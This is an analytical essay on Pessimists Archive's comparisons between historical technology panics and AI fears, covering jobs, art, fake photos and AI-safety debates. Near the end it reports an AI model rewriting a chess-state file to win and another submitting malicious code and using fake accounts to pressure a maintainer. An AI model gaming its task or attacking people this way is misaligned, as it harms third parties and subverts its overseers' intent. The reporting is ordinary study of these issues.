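# Pessimists Archive and Louis Anslow on AI fears since ChatGPT

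## What Pessimists Archive is, how it turned to AI and how its posts spread

Pessimists Archive, an online project run by the writer and technologist Louis Anslow, collects old newspaper warnings about things that were then new, such as bicycles, radio and the Walkman. Since OpenAI released its chatbot ChatGPT in November 2022, Anslow and the project's guest writers have used the collection to write about generative AI, systems that produce text, images, sound or code on request. They argue that today's fears about AI repeat earlier generations' fears about machines that nobody minds now. People who worry about AI answer that the harmlessness of earlier machines is weak evidence that AI will be harmless.

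The project is about moral panics, meaning public alarm about a supposed threat to society that is out of proportion to the harm. Calling an alarm a moral panic requires first deciding that the harm is small. That's easy for the bicycle, because everyone knows what happened, but the size of the harm is still in dispute for a technology only a few years old.

Pessimists Archive says on its website that it aims to educate people about "technophobia and moral panics" so that debates about new technology can be "rational" and "constructive". It also wants those debates to avoid "incumbent protectionism", roughly meaning an established trade's use of public worry to keep out a competitor. Such protectionism is a theme in many of its posts on AI.

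### From podcast to newsletter

Pessimists Archive was first the name of a podcast. *The makers behind Pessimists Archive Podcast*, a page on the product-launch site Product Hunt, lists Anslow as the maker of an episode on the Walkman in September 2016. Jason Feifer, editor-in-chief of Entrepreneur magazine, wrote, produced and hosted the show, according to Timber's *A Breakthrough in Growth From Advertising*. Accounts of Anslow's role differ slightly. Boulder Weekly's *‘Build For Tomorrow’* describes the podcast as a collaboration between Feifer and "digital archivist Louis Anslow", while timber (2020), in *Pessimists Archive*, calls the two co-hosts.

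Feifer then renamed the show Build For Tomorrow, saying that an optimistic programme needed an optimistic name. He had done so by 2 February 2021, the date of a listener's review in Quill Podcasting's *Build For Tomorrow (formerly Pessimists Archive)* (2021). Build For Tomorrow's *Did Pessimists Archive Change Its Name?* announced the change and said that the social media feeds would remain Pessimists Archive. The website also kept the old name, and a newsletter started at about the same time on the publishing platform Substack used it too. The podcast's last listed episode, of 14 March 2023, pointed listeners to Feifer's new show. ChatGPT was then less than four months old, so almost all of the Archive's case about AI comes from the newsletter.

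Feifer told Boulder Weekly that modern human behaviour is some 50,000 years old, and that every generation supposes everything will change in its own time. Feifer granted that this was possible but called it "statistically unlikely". Pessimists Archive kept this way of thinking, and its AI posts start from much the same presumption.

Interviewers and editors call Anslow the Archive's founder, creator, author or curator. Anslow finds the clippings and writes most of the posts, occasionally with a guest. In May 2025 the newsletter published an audio version of one post, made with Google's generative AI tool NotebookLM, with a note that humans had checked it for errors.

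### How a post works

A typical Pessimists Archive post takes an old clipping, tells the story around it and sets it beside something in the current news. One example is *New York Once Banned Free Legal Advice Over Radio*, from 6 March 2026. In the 1930s a New York radio programme called Good Will Court broadcast real defendants getting legal advice, often because they could not afford a lawyer. Legal associations protested, and in 1936 New York banned free legal advice on the air. Anslow adds the current news in a line of "context" at the top, writing that a proposed New York bill "seeks to prevent use of AI for legal aid".

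There is something to the comparison, since both measures protect a licensed profession's hold on giving advice. But the bill is a good deal wider than that line suggests. As Yolin (2026), in *New York Bill Would Create Liability for Chatbot Proprietors Offering Professional Advice*, explains, it would bar anyone who owns, operates or deploys a chatbot from letting it give "substantive" advice that would count as unlicensed practice if it came from a human. It covers the professions licensed under the state's Education Law, medicine among them, as well as the practice of law. A quarrel over lawyers and radio in 1936 is not much help in judging whether chatbots give safe medical advice. (The newsletter's subtitle also attributes the move to New York City, when the bill belongs to the State Senate.)

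Anslow often leaves the lesson of a post unstated. The subtitle of an October 2026 post about mathematicians and computers ends "Remind you of anything?", and he closes a June 2026 post on 1990s security software by asking whether "it is different this time". This makes the posts quick to read and a little hard to argue with, because a reader who rejects the parallel has no explicit claim to dispute. A January 2023 post was more direct, with the subtitle "Banning Smartphones, Social Media and AI Like ChatGPT is Stupid".

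### The turn to AI

At the start of 2023, New York City's school district blocked ChatGPT on school computers. Pessimists Archive responded with *Before the AI Panic*, a newsletter from early that year that described teachers' past protests against calculators, computers, Wikipedia and Google. The same issue compared a new lawsuit over AI and copyright with the backlash against music sampling in the 1980s.

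Its main example was a 1984 newspaper article on the decline of the slide rule, the sliding ruler that engineers and students used for multiplication before electronic calculators. The Archive had already devoted a post to the article in January, *When Educators Mourned the Slide Rule*. In the article, John Strack, a physics teacher, worried that schools would train people to punch in numbers without teaching them the underlying concepts. Bruce Campbell, a mathematician and computer scientist, said that a slide rule user is "constantly aware of the magnitude" of a problem, while someone with a calculator leaves that to the device and can lose the feel for it.

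The Archive dismisses both concerns in its commentary. It says Strack's worry "is no longer relevant in modern times" because there are now plenty of resources for learning to program, and that calculators are faster than slide rules. This seems too quick. Campbell's point was about what happens to a person's sense of number, not about speed, and the post offers no evidence on that either way. The slide rule did disappear, but Campbell may still have been right. The clipping shows only that teachers in 1984 feared a machine would do their pupils' thinking for them, so the fear that greeted ChatGPT in schools was not new.

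More posts followed quickly. Two of the 2023 titles use the phrase "AI doomer", an often dismissive label for people who think AI may well cause a catastrophe. Posts in the first half of 2023 applied this sort of comparison to the AI-risk writer Eliezer Yudkowsky and to Ted Kaczynski, the Unabomber. The table lists a selection of posts related to AI, with the number of reactions (Substack's equivalent of likes) shown for each on Pessimists Archive in late 2026.

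| Date | Title | Reactions |
|---|---|---|
| 22 March 2023 | Robots Have Been About to Take All the Jobs for 100 Years | 96 |
| 3 June 2023 | The Original AI Doomer: Dr. Norbert Wiener | 33 |
| 24 January 2024 | When the Mac was a Munition | 37 |
| 24 September 2024 | The 1912 War on Fake Photos | 50 |
| 6 March 2026 | New York Once Banned Free Legal Advice Over Radio | 35 |
| 17 June 2026 | Before MYTHOS, SATAN: a 1990s Software Satanic Panic | 39 |
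| 12 October 2026 | The 1st Time Machines Mogged Mathematicians | 41 |

Pessimists Archive has posted much less often since then. Its site index lists 22 or 23 posts for 2023, depending on whether one from around New Year belongs to that year. It lists about 16 for 2024, 13 for 2025 and five for January to November 2026, three of which touched on AI.

Seven of the 2023 posts have AI, robots or OpenAI in the title, and six of those had appeared by the middle of June. Most of what the Archive has written about AI therefore dates from the first months after ChatGPT's release and concerns systems far weaker than the ones people argue about now. That doesn't make it wrong, because the argument was always more about how people react to machines than about the machines themselves. But the Archive has written much less about AI in the years when AI changed most.

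### How the posts travel

The clippings circulate on Bluesky and on X, where the account is @PessimistsArc. Longer pieces also appear on other sites. Freethink, a magazine about science and technology, has eight on its *Louis Anslow* page. Big Think's *Pessimists Archive* page has a dozen, including one on whether Yudkowsky is a false prophet and another telling film-makers not to fear for their jobs. HumanProgress' *Pessimists Archive* page reprints four posts from around the start of 2023, including the one against banning ChatGPT.

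The parallel with AI tends to become blunter when a post moves from the newsletter to Freethink. In the newsletter, the subtitle of the 1912 post mentions only fake photographs of a president and calls to regulate "analog photo editing". The Freethink version adds the suggestion that the government's mistakes of a century ago could guide the regulation of AI-manipulated images. The post on the Mac began as a story about a computer that the US government classed as a supercomputer. On Freethink, it also includes the question of whether today's AI rules will look "similarly outdated".

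Outside the Archive, Anslow writes opinion pieces for the press and gives talks and interviews. A biography at The Daily Beast mentions praise from the psychologist Steven Pinker and coverage in The Washington Post, Newsweek and Harvard's Nieman Lab. The *Louis Anslow* page for Devcon, a conference for Ethereum blockchain developers, advertises a talk on why people misjudge new technologies. The Rational Optimist Society's *New Podcast* interviewed Anslow about "the only AI fear to take seriously". In *New Podcast*, an interview for the same society, McBride introduces Anslow as having "documented more tech hysteria than anyone else I know". In *Luddite Populism*, Tracinski talks with Anslow about hostility to technology on the left and the right. These hosts mostly agree with Anslow already, so the interviews are better evidence of the Archive's standing among technology optimists than of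 its reach beyond them.

The largest boost came on 6 June 2023 from Marc Andreessen, the co-founder of the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, in *Why AI Will Save the World*, an essay of about 7,000 words. Andreessen (2023) writes that every technology that matters has set off a moral panic, "a social contagion" that convinces people the new thing will destroy the world or society. He says "the fine folks at Pessimists Archive" have documented these episodes and "their history makes the pattern vividly clear", with a link to the Archive's home page. In the next sentence, he says the present panic is not even the first about AI and links to the newsletter's post on the mathematician Norbert Wiener. That post was three days old, so Andreessen was presumably following the newsletter at the time.

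Andreessen relies only partly on the clippings. He concedes that a moral panic can form around "a legitimate concern" and that many new technologies have had bad outcomes, and then takes up the risks of AI one at a time. But the Archive is important to his essay because it supplies the pattern of past panics, and he declares the current alarm "a full-blown moral panic" before considering whether any of the alarmed people are right. Alan Jacobs, a literary scholar who posted an annotated copy of the essay, used a margin note to ask Andreessen and the Archive what is probably the hardest question the project faces: has anyone ever correctly predicted a bad outcome from a technology, and if so, where are those people in the Archive?

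At least one reader found the Archive through Andreessen's essay. Steven Sidley, a professor of practice at the University of Johannesburg, wrote in Daily Maverick's *We’re not all going to die* that it was Andreessen "from whom I learnt about the existence of the Pessimist's Archive". Sidley admitted to having recently fallen for gloomy stories about AI and found the essay "refreshing and convincing". Sidley called the clippings "amusing in hindsight", then immediately raised the worry that a "froth of moral panic about AI" would produce bad policy. The Archive is meant to have this effect, but Sidley is only one reader and confessed to being "a bit of a fanboy" of Andreessen's.

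### Audience and money

Figures for the audience are thin. The podcast averaged 50,000 listeners an episode in September 2020, by timber's account, but that was Feifer's show, two years before ChatGPT. For the newsletter, the directory page Reletter's *Pessimists Archive Newsletter* counted 117 issues in May 2026 and gave no public number of subscribers. (It also described the newsletter as weekly, which by then it was not.)

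On Pessimists Archive's own list, the five posts of 2026 drew between 16 and 72 reactions each, and the most popular was about New Year's resolutions. The post on robots and jobs has 96, the most on the newsletter's list of top posts, but a piece about beepers has 80, about twice as many as the recent AI posts. So AI isn't obviously these readers' favorite subject. Reactions also don't track influence very well. The Wiener post has 33, though Andreessen put it in front of a huge audience. Neither reactions nor download figures can show whether readers changed their minds about AI or already agreed. Andreessen's citation is better evidence that the posts matter in the public argument, though he may have used the Archive to illustrate a view he already held.

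Readers, sponsors and institutional backers fund Pessimists Archive. On its website, the project thanks organisations that support it "in the name of encouraging and defending technological progress", sells merchandise and invites advertising and licensing deals. Its post *Before MYTHOS, SATAN* (2026) offers readers a Substack subscription for $20 a month, or the chance to become a "Pessimists Patron" for $100 a month on X or $1,000 a year on Substack. The project also takes tax-deductible gifts through other nonprofits.

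That June 2026 post also had a sponsor, the Foundation for Individual Rights and Expression (FIRE), an American free-speech group. The Archive disclosed this at the top and bottom of the post. In the message at the bottom, FIRE told readers that they already "know the pattern" of new technology, public anxiety and institutions reaching for control. It also listed "AI policy" among the areas where it fights censorship. The post was sympathetic to releasing powerful security software to everyone, so its author and sponsor had similar aims. There is no sign that FIRE shaped the text, and sponsorship doesn't make a clipping from 1995 any less genuine. But the Archive depends on people who want to defend technological progress, so it has little financial reason to look for warnings that came true.

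## Jobs, creative work and fake images

Pessimists Archive makes its fullest case about AI and work in *Robots Have Been About to Take All the Jobs for 100 Years*, a March 2023 post on technological unemployment. The term means job loss caused by machines replacing labour faster than new work appears. The post goes through a century of warnings decade by decade, and its argument rests mostly on how often they were repeated.

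### A century of warnings about jobs

According to Pessimists Archive, Raymond Fosdick of the Rockefeller Foundation asked an audience at Wellesley College in 1922 whether education could "run fast enough" for people to beat the machines. The Depression then seemed to prove the worriers right. In 1931 Albert Einstein blamed "man-made machines" for the distress of the times, and the economist John Maynard Keynes wrote of a "new disease, technological unemployment". But Keynes's essay *Economic Possibilities for our Grandchildren* (1930) calls the disease "a temporary phase of maladjustment" and looks forward to shorter hours and much greater wealth, so his view was closer to the Archive's than to Einstein's.

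The fear that machines would take people's jobs kept coming back. In 1940 President Franklin Roosevelt warned Congress that the country had not yet found a way to employ workers displaced by machines, and the president of MIT publicly disagreed. Dwight Eisenhower said in 1955 that such fears had "plagued people for 150 years and always proved groundless". The Kennedy administration took them more seriously, and its labour secretary talked of workers ending up on a "slag heap". In 1995 Jeremy Rifkin warned in *The End of Work* that a workless world would undermine modern society. The Archive points out that when it published its post 28 years later, the United States had just reported its best employment numbers since the 1960s.

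The post's conclusion is more modest than its title. The Archive grants that technology takes jobs, and writes that "how fast it will take them and how many it will create" is still in dispute. It adds that people find it much easier to imagine someone losing a job than many people gaining jobs that don't exist yet.

The point about imagination seems right. The economist Imas writes in *Someday we will all be artists* that six in ten of the jobs people do today did not exist in 1940. But old newspapers can't show how fast AI will take jobs or how many it will create, so someone could agree with the whole post and still expect AI to destroy jobs faster than new ones appear.

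One reader who commented under the post expected just that. The reader wrote that AI automates human cognition, which leaves nothing for people to do, and that the only equivalent in history is the car replacing the horse: "We're the horse now." Another comment, "But this time, this time is different", presumably mocks that reader but doesn't answer the argument. When an assembly line took over a worker's task, the worker could move to something that still needed a person, often work that required more judgement and less muscle. Horses had only muscle to offer, so once engines supplied it more cheaply, they had no other work to move to, however rich the economy became. The Archive's earlier episodes ended well because people could move to other work, and they lose that option if AI takes over judgement too.

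The Archive's own clippings contain a partial answer to the horse argument. In the 1950s people already worried about factories run by electronic "brains", and in the 1960s office workers feared for their jobs. Computers did take over much of the calculating and filing that had once counted as mental work, but office employment grew anyway. Imas's answer is that as machines make ordinary goods cheap, people will spend more on things they value because a human made them. That may be true, but horses kept some work of this kind too, in racing and riding, and there are far fewer of them than there were before the car. The horse argument is therefore hard to dismiss, though it depends on AI that can do nearly all mental work more cheaply than people can. Nobody can test that with clippings, and employment figures are a better place to look for early signs.

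### What the employment figures show

In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) used records from the American payroll company ADP that cover 3.5 to 5 million employees a month, up to June 2026. They sorted occupations into five groups by exposure to AI, an estimate of how far language models could automate a job's tasks, and tracked employment in each group from November 2022, when ChatGPT was released.

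They found no widespread loss of jobs. Total employment in the sample rose by about 6%, and even the most exposed group grew by about 4%. But among workers aged 22 to 25, employment fell by about 11% in the two most exposed groups and rose by about 10% in the other three. Employment of young people in exposed jobs is therefore about 19% lower than if it had kept pace with the other three groups (0.89 divided by 1.10 is about 0.81). Experienced workers show no comparable gap. Employers mostly hired fewer young people rather than dismissing more. The declines are concentrated in occupations where people use AI to do tasks for them, while employment is flat or rising where AI mainly complements the worker.

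The gap has widened from 15% in the data up to July 2025. Brynjolfsson and colleagues don't claim that AI caused it. The gap shrinks when they account for education, some of the divergence began before ChatGPT, and national surveys show a smaller gap. Remote work is another possible cause. Dobson (2026), in *Is it AI or is it remote work that’s spiking youth unemployment?*, reports research suggesting that working from home weakens employers' incentive to hire young people. But the gap persists when the Stanford researchers control for remote work, and a policy brief from SIEPR, an economic policy institute at Stanford, cites other American and British research with similar results on hiring.

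Genre and Parpais reported on a survey of some 7,000 French firms that the Banque de France, the country's central bank, ran in early 2026. The firms expected AI to reduce employment moderately over the next three years. Two-thirds of those with 20 or more employees already used generative AI, mainly in support functions.

In Canada, by contrast, Statistics Canada found little sign that AI caused the fall in youth hiring, according to MoneySense's *Little evidence AI is to blame for decline in youth hiring*. But a general slump in youth hiring can't explain the American gap, because young people's employment grew in American jobs less exposed to AI.

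The Archive has been right so far about total employment. More than three years after ChatGPT, none of these studies finds mass unemployment caused by AI, although the French Treasury's *Artificial Intelligence and Its Effects on Employment* (2026) cautions that it is too early to determine the overall effect. But people have always worried about particular jobs as well as the total. The Archive mentions the visible impact of recorded sound on musicians in the 1930s, then moves on to the next decade. New jobs elsewhere in the economy would not have been much comfort to a cinema violinist, and a 23-year-old who can't get a first job as a programmer is in a similar position now. Employment figures up to June 2026 can't settle the horse argument, because they come from a labour market in which AI still leaves a lot of mental work to people.

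### Lawyers against the radio

Workers who fear a new technology sometimes manage to stop it. The Archive's March 2026 post describes one such case, *Good Will Court*, a radio programme that broadcast free legal advice in the 1930s. By 1936, according to the post, it had a national deal with NBC and was among the ten most popular programmes in the country. New York bar associations threatened to disbar the judges and lawyers who took part, and Chicago's accused the show of exploiting "human misery for commercial purposes". A memorandum defending the programme argued that the objectors were selfishly protecting a particular class. A court sided with the objectors, ruling that any attorney who gave free legal advice on the radio or in a newspaper was guilty of professional misconduct. The sponsors left and the show went off the air.

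Anslow's best point here is that the people who lost out in 1936, those who couldn't afford a lawyer, are much like those who might now ask a chatbot. If New York makes chatbot companies liable for substantive legal advice, many of these people may get no advice at all rather than better advice.

The comparison is weaker on the quality of advice, because qualified lawyers and judges gave the advice on *Good Will Court*, while a chatbot generates its own. The episode also fits poorly with the post about robots and jobs. Lawyers kept this work because a court stopped the broadcasts, so their fear of losing it may have been well founded.

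### Photography, dinosaurs and AI art

On creative work, Anslow's main precedent is photography. In 1859 the poet Charles Baudelaire called it "the refuge of every would-be painter", and critics of AI art now make similar complaints about laziness. In *Art Has Always Been Artificial* (2023), Anslow argues that all art depends on tools and that each new tool attracts the same contempt. Paint in tubes let painters work outside the studio, and Renoir said there would have been no Impressionism without it. In 2011 many people mocked a New Yorker cover that David Hockney made on a digital device. Anslow concludes that machines have historically augmented imagination "rather than competing with and replacing it". The article first ran in Freethink as *Is the disruption caused by AI art actually new*.

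Anslow is careful with some of this material. He tells readers that nobody has verified the story that the painter Paul Delaroche declared painting dead on seeing a photograph, although the remark would suit the argument. He adds that Delaroche soon praised photography as a service to art.

A related piece in NewArt, Anslow's publication on technology and creativity, is titled *Photography Created Many 'Last Mile Perfection' Jobs, Will AI?* The "last mile" is the finishing work needed to turn what a machine produces into what a customer will pay for. Photography created such work for retouchers in portrait studios and, before colour film was common, for people employed to paint black-and-white prints by hand. Hyperallergic describes one of these painters, Rawson, who coloured aerial photographs for Whites Aviation in New Zealand and saw the job as a rare creative opportunity for a young woman.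 Her employer brought back plant samples from shoots so the painters could match the greens.

Kodachrome colour film then undercut hand-colouring. More recently, in product photography, 3D modelling has taken over what used to be the most technical work in the trade, according to Fstoppers' *How Photographers Made Themselves Replaceable*. A last-mile job consists of what a machine can't yet do, so it lasts only until the machine improves. Photography went without cheap colour for generations, long enough for people to have careers as colourists. Generative AI has improved far faster, so its last-mile jobs may not last nearly as long.

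Photography could have helped painting as an art while hurting it as a trade. According to the Getty Museum, a caricaturist of the time drew artists killing themselves for fear of the daguerreotype, an early kind of photograph, but photography and the older arts actually enriched each other. Shafe's *The Art of Victorian Photography* says that photography put portrait painters out of business. Anslow mostly defends the claim about art. So does Hertzmann (2022), who argues in *When Machines Change Art* that image generators are software tools people use to make art and that computers will almost certainly never be artists. Even if Hertzmann is right, illustrators could still lose clients.

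Anslow comes closer to the question of jobs in a piece about Steven Spielberg, which Big Think republished. Spielberg had told the talk-show host Stephen Colbert that books, films and music written by machines terrified him. Anslow replies with a story from the making of Spielberg's *Jurassic Park*. Phil Tippett, hired to animate the dinosaurs with physical models, saw the first computer-generated one and said "I've become extinct!" But the computer animators needed his knowledge of how animals move, and he stayed on as dinosaur supervisor. College of Charleston's *The 'Jurassic' Evolution* (2025) supports the story, describing how the effects company built a model dinosaur fitted with sensors so that stop-motion animators could pose it by hand and feed the movement into the computer.

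Tippett has since taken up generative AI as well. In Cartoon Brew's *Phil Tippett On His Studio’s Use Of Generative AI*, he calls it "a creative partner" and compares the change to his experience in the 1990s. His case is good evidence that a skilled artist can adapt twice, but much weaker evidence about ordinary animators, since he was already one of the most admired people in the field and runs his own studio.

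Artists also object to image generators being trained on their work. Photography isn't a useful precedent here, because a camera doesn't have to learn from huge numbers of existing pictures as an image generator does. Jay Balamurugan raises the same objection about AI images of dinosaurs in IFLScience's *Bringing Extinct Animals to Life*. Since no one can photograph a living dinosaur, AI has to learn from artists' reconstructions, and most of those artists never agreed to it. Balamurugan says the head of the *Jurassic Park* T. rex keeps turning up in the results. Anslow writes in the Spielberg piece that if viral AI images had credits, most of the names would be human. That is a fair point against the idea that the machine creates alone, but it is also roughly the artists' complaint, since they get no credit or fee.

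The evidence on earnings is thin and mostly anecdotal. AI Central's *The Market for Imperfection*, based on conversations with illustrators and their agents at the end of 2025, reports that some illustrators had thrived that year. Clients wanted visibly handmade work such as woodcuts, hand lettering and uneven lines. This fits Anslow's optimism, and Imas's theory even better. But agents represent illustrators who are still getting commissions, so these conversations would miss anyone who had given up and can't show whether illustrators as a group earned more or less.

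### The 1912 bill against fake photographs

*The 1912 War on Fake Photos* is probably Pessimists Archive's best post on an AI-related subject, partly because the Archive admits that the harm was real. According to the post, tourists in Washington in 1911 could buy a fake photograph of themselves with President William Taft. A US attorney ordered the sales to stop, although they broke no law. The next year, police found such a photograph on a fugitive wanted for people trafficking, who had reportedly used it to win his victims' trust. Senator Henry Cabot Lodge, who had reportedly come across a photograph of himself with a man he had never met, introduced a bill on 29 July 1912.

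The bill would have made it a crime to make, sell, publish or show a "fraudulent or untrue photograph" of anyone without their permission. The penalty would have been up to six months in jail or a fine of up to $1,000, about $32,000 in today's money. A Pennsylvania newspaper applauded the attempt to stop "photographic crimes". The magazine American Photography called the bill "indefensible" and warned that it would expose photographers and publishers to "blackmailing suits". The Senate apparently never voted on it, and by 1913 fake photographs with President Woodrow Wilson were on sale.

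(Taft's own side wasn't above this sort of thing. A picture of him riding a water buffalo, apparently meant to please Filipinos, was a cut-and-paste job from a photograph of him on a horse. The newsletter dates its appearance to 1913. Freethink's *America tried to ban fake photos in 1912* has 1923, which can't be right for something it places a year after the bill.)

The Archive argues that the bill was too broad and aimed at "speculative" harms instead of proven ones. If it had passed, removing a stranger from an Instagram photo could now be a federal crime. Criminals were already using fake nude photographs of women. Chicago police arrested a gang for selling them in 1891, and another gang was using them for blackmail in 1905, but nobody mentioned these cases in defence of the bill. The Archive says a narrower law might have dealt with such crimes a century ago.

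The criticism about breadth is fair, but "speculative" doesn't quite fit. The trafficker had reportedly already used his fake, and the Archive presents that as the reason people demanded a law. Some later coverage was less careful. Techdirt's *The 1912 War On Fake Photos* (2024) reprinted the post, but PetaPixel's *113 Years Ago, the US Tried to Outlaw Fake Photographs* (2025) said the outrage "nearly led to a national ban", which overstates the bill's progress, since it never reached a vote.

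Recent American law has partly followed the Archive's advice. Deepfakes are realistic fake pictures, video or audio of real people, made with AI. The Take It Down Act of 2025 makes it a crime to publish intimate deepfakes and requires websites to remove them within 48 hours of a victim's request. This is a narrow rule against a harm people have known about since at least 1891. A broader proposal, the NO FAKES Act, has met almost the same objection as Lodge's bill. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, accepts in its *NO FAKES Act One Pager* (2025) that deceptive AI replicas cause real harm but argues that the bill would let people sue over any image they dislike.

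Narrow laws leave gaps, however. Bloomberg Government's *Deepfakes Are Hard to Punish* explains why a lawsuit rarely helps the victim of a deepfake those laws don't cover. A court can order the person who made it to stop, but the order doesn't bind strangers who share it, and a case takes at least 18 months to reach trial. The Washington photo shops of 1911 were much easier to deal with because an official could visit them. The best reply to the Archive is therefore about scale. People have long faked photographs, but a retoucher worked on one picture at a time, and now anyone can make a convincing fake in seconds and send it around the world.

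## Human extinction and the dispute with AI-safety advocates

Pessimists Archive has no earlier outcome to cite on existential risk from AI, the risk that advanced AI causes human extinction or a permanent loss of human control over the future, because old newspapers contain no case of humanity dying out. Instead, it mostly compares people. Four pieces from 2023 compare those who warn about AI with an earlier figure whose warnings failed or with a murderer, or compare their warnings with their own past alarms about social media. The main targets are AI-safety advocates, the researchers and campaigners who want the risks of advanced AI studied and reduced, some of whom favour a pause.

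### Yudkowsky and the population bomb

The earliest piece is by a guest writer. Archie McKenzie's *Is AI Fear this Century’s Overpopulation Scare?* (2023), published in the newsletter on 31 March, likens Eliezer Yudkowsky to the Stanford biologist Paul Ehrlich. Yudkowsky had just written in Time magazine that building a superhuman AI would most likely kill everyone on Earth. Ehrlich had declared in his 1968 book *The Population Bomb* that the battle to feed humanity was already lost. World population then grew from three and a half billion to more than eight billion, but the famines he predicted never happened, because farming became far more productive.

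McKenzie sees both men as the same type, a fatalist who adopts a scientific manner, attracts educated followers and never admits a mistake. The comparison is strongest on policy. Governments in India and China responded to fears of overpopulation with forced sterilisation and the one-child policy. A false alarm can therefore do terrible harm, and Yudkowsky was also asking governments for drastic measures, including a readiness to destroy rogue data centres by airstrike.

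The comparison is much less use for deciding whether Yudkowsky is wrong. Ehrlich's forecast failed because he underrated human inventiveness. Yudkowsky fears that people will be inventive enough to build something they can't control, so a burst of invention like the one that defeated Ehrlich could bring the danger closer. (It could also make AI safer, if enough of the invention went into controlling it.)

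McKenzie also asks for the latest date by which Yudkowsky would admit he was wrong. Ehrlich, then 90, still maintained that he had only got his dates wrong. The demand is fair, and McKenzie quotes something close to an answer. Yudkowsky once said that children conceived in 2022 had only "a fair chance" of living to see kindergarten, which they should start around 2028. If they live that long, it won't refute him, since he allowed for it, but it will count against his timetable. *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* (Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu, 2025) makes a similar complaint about a later book by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares.

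The writer Rutger Bregman, who used to think that young researchers working on rogue AI were wasting their talent, thinks the forecasting record favours AI-safety advocates. In *Yes, you should panic about AI*, Bregman (2026) writes that a few experts whose claims about AI sounded "completely insane" have kept being right for a decade, while those who called it a con or expected it to stop improving have kept being wrong. This is a serious answer to the charge that AI doomers are always wrong, but predicting what a technology will be able to do is different from predicting what it will do to people. Ehrlich, for example, was right that the population would boom but wrong that mass starvation would follow.

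McKenzie argues directly about AI in only one paragraph, but does address the pessimists' specific arguments there. Quintin Pope's *My Objections to “We’re All Gonna Die with Eliezer Yudkowsky”* (2023), from the same month, mentions a complaint that optimists tended not to do this.

Yudkowsky compared people fighting a rogue AI to a ten-year-old playing against Stockfish 15, a powerful chess program. McKenzie calls chess a terrible metaphor for the world, because it has fixed limits, gives both sides equal forces and is so easy to simulate that a program can practise against itself millions of times. That is a good reason to doubt that the methods behind superhuman chess would produce a superhuman military commander. But McKenzie's reply doesn't address Yudkowsky's point, which was about what would happen to people if an AI that much better than them existed.

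McKenzie adds that Yudkowsky assumes there are no diminishing returns on intelligence. There may well be some, since even a very intelligent system has to wait for its experiments to finish. But that is reassuring only if returns fall steeply at around the human level, and McKenzie offers no evidence that they do.

The claim that nobody was "anywhere close" to building such a system has held up worst. As of late 2026, AI agents often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more, and AI has settled famous open problems in mathematics. No system yet beats the best people at everything, and well-informed people disagree about when one will. But even Ege Erdil, one of the critics who complained of unfalsifiable stories, thinks it could be soon. In a November 2026 debate that Dwarkesh Patel published as *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, Erdil gave about a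 20% chance that an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves AI, will produce systems better than any human expert before 2029, and a median date of 2040 for full automation.

### Norbert Wiener's prophecies

Anslow's post of 3 June 2023, *The Original AI Doomer: Dr. Norbert Wiener*, is about the founder of cybernetics, the study of control and communication in machines and living things. In a lecture at the end of 1959, Wiener recalled that the writer Samuel Butler had predicted in the 1860s that machines would come to rule over people. They hadn't, but Wiener said the situation had changed because machines had advanced so far and so fast. Arthur Samuel of IBM replied that a machine "is not a genie", has no will of its own and gives out nothing that people haven't put in.

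Pessimists Archive likens the current dispute to the one between Norbert Wiener and Arthur Samuel, with the AI researcher Yann LeCun, who rejects the extinction warnings, in Samuel's role. It concludes that neither Wiener's prophecies nor Samuel Butler's came true, then jokes that this time, "like last time", it is different. The joke works because Wiener excused Butler's failure the same way people now excuse Wiener's.

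But not all of Wiener's predictions failed. He expected factories almost without employees and mass unemployment, which hasn't happened in the about 75 years since. He also said that the catastrophe Butler foresaw would come nearer as machines became more capable. That warning was conditional, and the machines of 1959 were very far from meeting the condition. A reader made this point under the post, writing that Wiener's generation had underestimated how hard human-level AI would be to build: "We've never actually been close to it before in history. But we are now."

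Wiener's most specific prediction, in an essay he drafted for The New York Times in 1949, was that machines would do what people actually ask, "and not what we ought to ask them to do". He illustrated this with "The Monkey's Paw", a story in which a father's wish leads to his son's death, on a typescript page that Anslow reproduces in Freethink's *AI doomerism isn’t new. Meet the original alarmist*. Wiener also imagined factories that bankrupted their owners by following orders too literally.

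AI systems now do this sort of thing. In early 2025 Palisade Research, a nonprofit that studies dangerous AI behaviour, told several models to win against the chess engine Stockfish and described the results in *Demonstrating specification gaming in reasoning models*. The researchers had not specified that the models must win by playing chess, and OpenAI's o1-preview sometimes stopped trying to outplay the engine and rewrote the file that recorded the position of the pieces, giving itself a winning one.

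In July 2026, during a cybersecurity test by the UK AI Security Institute with internet access on and safeguards off, Anthropic's model Claude Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and made fake accounts to pressure its maintainer. The institute reported in *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026) that no harm resulted. When it replayed the scenario and told the model that its target was a real person with no part in the test, the model attacked just as often. Yet when asked separately, the model often said that such an attack would be harmful. So these failures don't always happen because a model misunderstands what people would want.

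Neither case killed anyone, and some experienced people remain unpersuaded, including Jerry Kaplan, whom Lehmann (2026) interviewed in *AI Doomers Are Wrong, Says AI Veteran Jerry Kaplan* about what the recent incidents with rogue agents did and didn't show. A model that cheats at chess is also a long way from one that ends the human race. But Wiener's warning about literal obedience did come true, and Anslow quotes it in his post only a few paragraphs before declaring that Wiener's prophecies failed.

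### Kaczynski and the case against regulation

Later in June 2023, after Ted Kaczynski died, the newsletter covered the passages on AI in his 1995 manifesto. Kaczynski had killed three people with mail bombs. He imagined that people might come to depend so heavily on intelligent machines that switching them off would be suicide, or that a small elite might control the machines and reduce everyone else to "the status of domestic animals". Even if AI never reached the human level, he expected it to take most low-skilled work and leave the remaining workers competing endlessly to acquire new skills. He proposed dumping "the whole stinking system".

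Pessimists Archive allows that Kaczynski may have identified some real problems. It says he was right about pollution but wrong to oppose technologies, such as nuclear power, that could reduce it. It also argues that if there is a danger of an elite few controlling powerful AI, over-regulating AI "would almost certainly increase that risk".

The post doesn't explain why, and "almost certainly" is too strong. The usual argument is that a large company can afford lawyers and safety tests that would ruin a small competitor, which fits the Archive's general suspicion of established trades that ask for protection. This is plausible for a rule that binds every developer, such as a licence to train any model, but much less plausible for one that binds only the biggest. Leaving AI unregulated may not spread power either, because few companies can afford to build the most capable systems.

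One of two objections readers raised under the post was that the "ravings of the deranged" are almost no evidence of whether AI is dangerous. That seems right, and it applies equally to the commenter who wrote of Kaczynski, "He was right, though." An argument about AI isn't weaker because a murderer made it, and many people who never hurt anyone have made the same argument.

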